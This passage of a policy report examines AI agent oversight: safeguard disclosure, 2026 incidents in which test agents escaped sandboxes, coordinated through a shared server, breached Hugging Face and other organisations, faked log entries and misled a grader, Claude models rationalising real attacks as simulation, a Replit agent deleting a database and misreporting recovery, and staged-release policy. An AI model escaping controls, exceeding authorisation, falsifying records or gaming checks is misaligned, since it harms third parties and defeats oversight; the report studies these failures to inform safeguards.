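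### What developers disclose

Logs belong to the companies that keep them, so outsiders mostly work from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the index, does this systematically for 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Each product had to act with some independence, pursue complex goals, change things outside the chat and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skill. In addition, either the product needed a large following, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or have joined one of several industry groups or safety agreements. The 30 products are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

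The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each product, including its legal owner, tools, approval steps and safety tests. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

| Publicly documented by the end of 2025 | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reward or reporting scheme for security flaws | 18 |
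| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

Four products that can run without supervision had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. The Index has less information on usage limits, but it records that 12 products either gave customers no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached the provider's cap. ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, carried on by itself once started.

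An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some products' interfaces, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. A business platform may show its test results only to customers under contract, and a developer may withhold details of a defence so that attackers can't study it. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but companies made substantive comments on only four products, so some errors probably remain.

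Missing safety information is some evidence of a safety gap, though weak, since a company with good safety results has a reason to advertise them. But only nine products came with capability results, which companies have an even stronger reason to advertise, so many of these developers may just publish little. Disclosure doesn't prove safety either. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but it was also one of eight with known incidents or reported security concerns, possibly because people examine popular products more closely.

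Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Their evidence supports requiring disclosure more than it supports requiring any particular safeguard, because nobody outside these companies knows which safeguards are already in place. The Index describes products as of December 31, 2025, and at least one of them, Claude Code, has since changed how it handles approval.

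### Harm that the records miss

The companies that publish usage data choose what to measure and when to release it. Anthropic published its approval figures while launching and promoting a feature meant to replace approval. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company whose logs looked alarming would not have to publish them. Baumann and colleagues' public logs are a partial check, although programmers who agree to share their sessions may be more careful or enthusiastic than most.

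Programming also dominates the records, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's broad sample and almost everything in Claude Code. No other field exceeds a few percent. Habits that are reasonable in programming may be reckless in other fields, because programmers can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. A traveller can't test a hotel booking, and a patient can't take back a medical record that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

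Harm to third parties is even harder to find. A log contains what the agent sent and what it received. When an agent gives a travelling companion's passport details to a fraudulent site, the log may record only that the site accepted the form. The user sees a confirmation and has no reason to interrupt, and a model that later grades the session will probably rate it a success. More logging by the same companies would not reveal the harm, because it happens outside their systems. To find it, someone has to start with the injured person and trace the harm back to the agent.

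## Investigations of incidents caused by agents

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an intruder in its systems and worked out that it was a group of AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the break-in on July 16, before anyone, including OpenAI, knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software to decide what safeguards they needed. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to see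 the models' full abilities.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and this server could reach the internet. Agents found they could leave notes for one another on the server. They also reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the server, some of which were unknown to its maker.

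### Warnings before the breach

The problems began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

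A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the messages were. By the end of July 8, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.

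The June alert shows that oversight requires more than detection. The monitor worked, and the responders correctly identified the source but let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The attack

On July 10 an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Over the following weekend, agents used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of servers. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

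OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report did not give this number, but the company confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

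OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack took part. A tester who watched one agent at a time would probably have underestimated this danger, because much of it came from agents finding one another.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check that they had used the intended weakness. They therefore searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

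Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as permission. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person and that none alerted anyone.

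Agents also falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts had at least one false command or result in the log. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than human investigators, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent has no access to the software that writes it.

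### How the two companies found the cause

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Strict limits on what a model will answer can hinder the people who respond to incidents caused by agents.

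By July 13, Hugging Face had locked the agents out. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had taken control of some of OpenAI's servers. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

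OpenAI then shut down the research model and related versions, and paused one kind of training on models that it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the model less likely to compromise infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more.

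Those estimates come from a company that already knew what to look for. They also don't show what staff would have done with the alert, given that staff had let the run continue in June. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI had useful safeguards and didn't apply them to its riskiest tests.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and within a day found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the first search had missed.

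All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had to find a flag on another machine, but a misconfiguration let it reach the real internet.

- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
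- Claude Mythos 5 published a software package containing hidden malicious code on PyPI, a public site that distributes Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

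By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first disclosure, and neither had noticed the break-in. The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts, in some cases since April, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over.

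### Misconfiguration, misalignment or both

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat what it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this view in September and now attributes the models' behaviour to misalignment in the form of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

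Mythos 5 provides the clearest example of biased reasoning. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars said 2026.

A model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence of why it acted, so Anthropic also restarted the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped of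 its own accord kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Closing the connection would have prevented all four break-ins, and a more careful model would have stopped even with the connection open. But closing the connection does not make a model more careful when it does have access. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there too.

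Because of this difference, a clear list of permitted targets might have been enough for Opus 4.7 but probably not for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the other incidents it studied closely but not Mythos 5's, because the monitors also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. OpenAI's confidence in monitoring written reasoning may therefore not be justified for models whose reasoning is misleading.

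Newer models seem more careful. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### A false police tip and other cases

Some incidents involved no hacking. On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

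Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. October reports in Fortune and The Business Times add that the tip had been marked as spam and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The direct damage was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

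Anthropic disclosed the two cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Four developers have now been affected, so poor practice at a single company cannot fully explain the incidents.

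Agents have also caused damage in ordinary commercial use. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. By his public account, he had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones. The agent already had access to change the live data, so his instruction was the only safeguard. A spending cap written into a prompt has the same weakness.

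### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Stage | Main safeguards that failed | Who discovered it | Delay | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Internal test, mostly of an unreleased model | Isolation; response to earlier alerts | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified the agents as its own | About 2 days to lock the agents out, 9 to identify them | Hugging Face: stolen credentials and data, rebuilt servers |
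| Claude break-ins disclosed in July | Tests in an outside company's environment | Network settings; no limits on targets | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about 3 months | Three organisations, and others that installed the package |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | Test of an early version | Network settings | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | About 7 months | Third parties |
| False police tip | Internal task with a released model | No check before submitting a form | Anthropic informed the police | 81 days until the police knew | Police; potentially the people in the case |
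| Replit database | Commercial use | Access to live data | The user | Short | The user, who recovered the data |

Lemkin noticed quickly because the missing data was his own. Outsiders had less chance of noticing harm. Hugging Face had a security team and AI tools for detecting intrusions, but the smaller victims of the Claude break-ins learned of them only when Anthropic called. People who don't know they have been harmed can't limit the damage or claim compensation. Requiring developers to search their records and notify victims could help these people more than a right to sue.

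Most of these cases happened in tests. Staging public access could not have prevented those, because the testing itself caused the harm. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have covered it. Testing can be riskier than public use in one respect, because testers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do.

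Developers could instead expand a model's access in stages inside the company, starting in a sealed environment and widening access only after checks. Anthropic now asks outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do something similar. Before a test, it asks them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox while it has no internet access, and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than tell the model it has no access, which may be false. During the test, a monitor should end any run that exceeds its limits. These precautions address the causes of the summer's incidents fairly directly, but they are conditions Anthropic sets for its partners and are not required by law.

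### What the investigations leave uncounted

Anthropic's first search does not give a useful failure rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access, and many of those agents may have had no connection or no reason to use one. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent had an opportunity to do harm. The search also missed a case. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which is reassuring about its own tests but is little evidence about its customers' agents or other developers' tests.

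Ordinary use is even harder to assess. Lemkin's case became known because he described it publicly. Nobody has counted the databases that agents have deleted without publicity, or the much larger number they have left intact.

Outside investigators also depend on the company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The broad account is well supported because OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure agree with it on the main events, but the findings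 about what motivated the agents being studied are less certain.

The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish so much detail, and that it chose to give the researchers access. Anthropic also volunteered its findings, then changed its explanation within weeks as it learned more. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose. The number of incidents a developer reports therefore depends on both how hard it searches and how safe its agents are. A regulator that penalised each report without requiring a search would give developers a reason to stop searching.

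## Staged releases from GPT-2 to 2026

Staged release addresses harm that begins once many people have a model. A check at launch comes too late to stop agents that break into other companies' systems during internal tests. The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a generative model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI published the smallest first and the largest nine months later.

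| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI's reasons for holding back the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for training people and software to detect it |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on GPT-2's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, and code for a detector |

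*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and four research partners studied GPT-2's capabilities between releases. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. People said yes about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% of the time for the two larger versions, roughly the same as for real Times articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick the results, found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that the final release, in November, would add less risk than the one before.

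The Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to generate text expressing each ideology. OpenAI's first simple detector recognised text from the smallest version of GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. By November, a better detector reached about 95% on the largest.

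OpenAI also watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found discussions of misuse and a few explicit plans for it, but no direct misuse. Most of the people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and the talk had died down by May. OpenAI concluded that the threat from such people was less immediate than it had thought. It acknowledged that it could not observe skilled groups, such as those backed by governments.

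### Why GPT-2 settles so little

The low level of visible misuse has at least three possible explanations. Staging may have given people time to prepare, GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much, or misuse may have gone undetected. We can't tell which is right without a comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February.

Two groups of students rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. The other group, at Brown University, published a similar model, partly to show that others could do it. OpenAI saw no significant misuse after that either, which is some evidence that an immediate full release would have done little harm. But the Brown model appeared after months of publicity about the danger, so a full release in February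 might have gone differently.

The replications also limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could rebuild the larger versions from what OpenAI had already published, so the delay could postpone their access to the model but not prevent it.

OpenAI published no threshold for moving from one stage of GPT-2's release to the next. It wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its releases, but not how many examples or how serious. Outsiders could read the evidence afterwards but could not tell in advance what would stop the next release.

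### Access that a developer can take back

Every step in the GPT-2 release was permanent, because people downloaded the model files. Most leading developers now keep their models on servers they control and provide access over the internet. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes this as controlled, arm's-length use. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying it.

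*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the first author of the GPT-2 report, places the choices on a six-position scale: fully closed, staged release, use through a developer-hosted website, access through a programming interface, files that anyone can download, and fully open. A developer can also vet some users for fuller access. With agents, it can vary the tools as well, for instance by offering written answers to everyone while holding back the ability to browse or run code.

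Hosted access lets developers correct mistakes after launch. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams list options including cutting off particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing an ability, forbidding a use and shutting the model down. They advise developers to make sure in advance that customer contracts allow these steps. Otherwise, a travel company that has built its booking service on a model may sue when the developer withdraws it.

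Staging also fails if someone steals the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service launched. According to Solaiman's paper, serious research on social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Five releases in 2026

By 2026, developers were staging access in several ways, and the US government had begun to intervene. The table compares five cases by their gate, meaning the condition or decision that determined who could use the model.

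| Model | Gate | Evidence used | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Vetted partners only | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | Defenders had access first |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls three days after launch | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | All users lost access for over two weeks |
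| GPT-5.6, June | Limited preview | Plans and abilities that OpenAI showed the government | OpenAI, at the government's request | Broad launch waited for clearance in July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's own safety standards | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Hosted launch, with weights 12 days later | A hacking test | Moonshot | Training left out cyberattack material |

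Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so the restriction was meant to give it to the people who maintain the software before attackers could use it. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces much of Washington's alarm about AI and hacking to the announcement of Mythos Preview.

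The restriction was more than a step towards general access, as Anthropic now stages access by type of user as well as by date. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

### The June order on pre-release review

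Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government a chance to examine some models even before the vetted partners do. President Trump signed it on June 2. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access and work with it to choose the trusted partners.

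News reports disagree about when the review period ends. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would receive access up to 30 days before broader release. Under the order itself, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Public release usually comes later, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public six weeks later, the government could have it from August 2, about ten weeks before the public. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the industry reportedly worried about the delay.

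The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance requirement. Its test for a covered frontier model also considers only hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but often deceives its users or spends their money without permission would not count.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel they must comply with review periods and a "trusted partners" tier. The government finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Nobody outside the process can say whether a reviewed model passed any tests, because the tests are classified and the framework is secret. The Federation of American Scientists argued that month, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*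 (2026), that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions.

### A model withdrawn after launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

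The government was apparently responding to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. This one affected limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That wording gives other developers little idea of what they would have to show. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

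The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. But withdrawing the entire model also deprived customers with no connection to the jailbreak of a tool they relied on. A narrower response, such as switching off the affected cybersecurity functions, might have dealt with the same problem.

The legal basis is doubtful too. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law covers access to outputs that a model has not yet produced. The government might have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

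Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Officials cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation had made much the same argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

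These two cases are good evidence that a voluntary system can work like a compulsory one, but weaker evidence that it does so for every model, because they happened within a month of each other and before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses its action and the developer can go to court. That would preserve what was useful about June's intervention, the quick response to a newly discovered danger, and remove much of the scope for favouritism.

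### Gates inside companies

In late September, OpenAI shelved its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

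The June order's tests would not have covered these faults, because neither is a cyber ability, though both matter a great deal for an agent. Shelving the model shows that a company's own release checks can stop a valuable product. It does not show that the checks are strict enough, because outsiders learn of failed models only when the company or a journalist reveals them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

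Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced a harder decision because it planned to publish its model's weights. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed less than a fifth of the gain. Anyone who downloads the model can try to restore the lost ability with further training.

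Moonshot launched the hosted model on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious fault, but much shorter than the weeks or months that Solaiman considers normal for serious research, and shorter than the 30 days in the US order. By December 3 the model led the open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If someone now finds a danger in it, Moonshot can update its own service but not the copies on other people's computers.

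### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29 Trump signed another order on AI, which only requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day he signed a separate, substantive accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk for xAI.

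Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
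- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Because the controls apply during training, the accord covers internal use, which a review before launch would miss. But a bad audit would not automatically delay a release, and the government cannot enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a critic they quote, thinks only legal liability, regulation and less racing between developers will reduce the risks.

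Several bills would go further than the accord. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. They would have to hand over the weights and details of how the model runs, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), or face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A large developer in a hurry might choose to pay a fine near the minimum to launch early.

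The bill would require a test, but the NSA could not reject the model or order the developer to fix anything, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. In June, by contrast, the government stopped Fable 5 without any formal test.

An earlier bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The programme is partly meant to give Congress test results on which to base later rules, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Hawley welcomed the June order but told Roll Call (2026) that he wanted his bill to make such reporting and monitoring mandatory. The draft Great American AI Act would keep federal testing voluntary. It would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

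The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, a federal centre for testing AI, might do little if the centre were short of staff. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed centre could hold up a safe model indefinitely.

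### What staging gains and what it costs

Staging lets a developer find problems while few people are exposed to them, and it gives others time to prepare. GPT-2's partners produced useful research on both. With models that are good at hacking, the time to prepare is probably the larger benefit, because a flaw a company has fixed stays fixed no matter which model an attacker uses later.

However, a head start helps only if defenders use it. If a rural hospital takes four months to install a security update, two months of early access for the software's maker will not protect the hospital in time. The June order partly addresses this by setting up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes. It also directs agencies to help hospitals, small banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

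Staged release delays access for everyone outside the early group, including people who would have used the model to fix software or do medical research. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and what the reviewers learn from it. GPT-5.6 was cleared less than two weeks after its preview. That short wait was justified if the review could have found a serious problem and served no purpose otherwise, but the public can't tell which is true when a review is secret.

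**Favoured insiders.** Early partners can use a better model before their competitors do, and whoever chooses the partners has power over them. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. More ordinary favouritism has already appeared. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that large companies had seen the government's framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

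*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board could choose a wider range of testers, who would not have to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results. Early access would still give the largest companies some advantage, because their software is the most widely used and they are therefore often the best partners for fixing security flaws. Publishing the selection criteria and limiting what partners may do with early access would help reduce that advantage.

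Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A competitor's release also shortens any head start gained by delaying a model, as the Brown students' model did with GPT-2. This is a good argument against long delays, but a less persuasive one against early access for defenders, who need to find flaws more urgently if attackers will soon have an unrestricted model from another source.

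**Open weights.** Gradual access is of little use if the last step is releasing the weights, because the developer then permanently loses control of the model. Developers of open models can reply that openness lets many more people study a model and build defences. Both points are reasons to put the most demanding check just before the weights are released. That check should cover what the model could do after people retrain it, since the hosted version's safeguards may not survive retraining.

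**Internal use.** Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch days before the Hugging Face breach. A few of the agents in the breach ran on a version of that model. The officials' review concerned public access, so it did not cover OpenAI's own tests. No government measure in force requires developers to stage access inside the company as well, although the September accord's internal controls come close.

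Staging also matters less for a model that is only slightly more capable than models already in public use, because an attacker gains little from getting it early. A reviewer with limited time should focus on large jumps in ability and on new kinds of access, such as the first version of an agent that can make payments.

### A gate for agents

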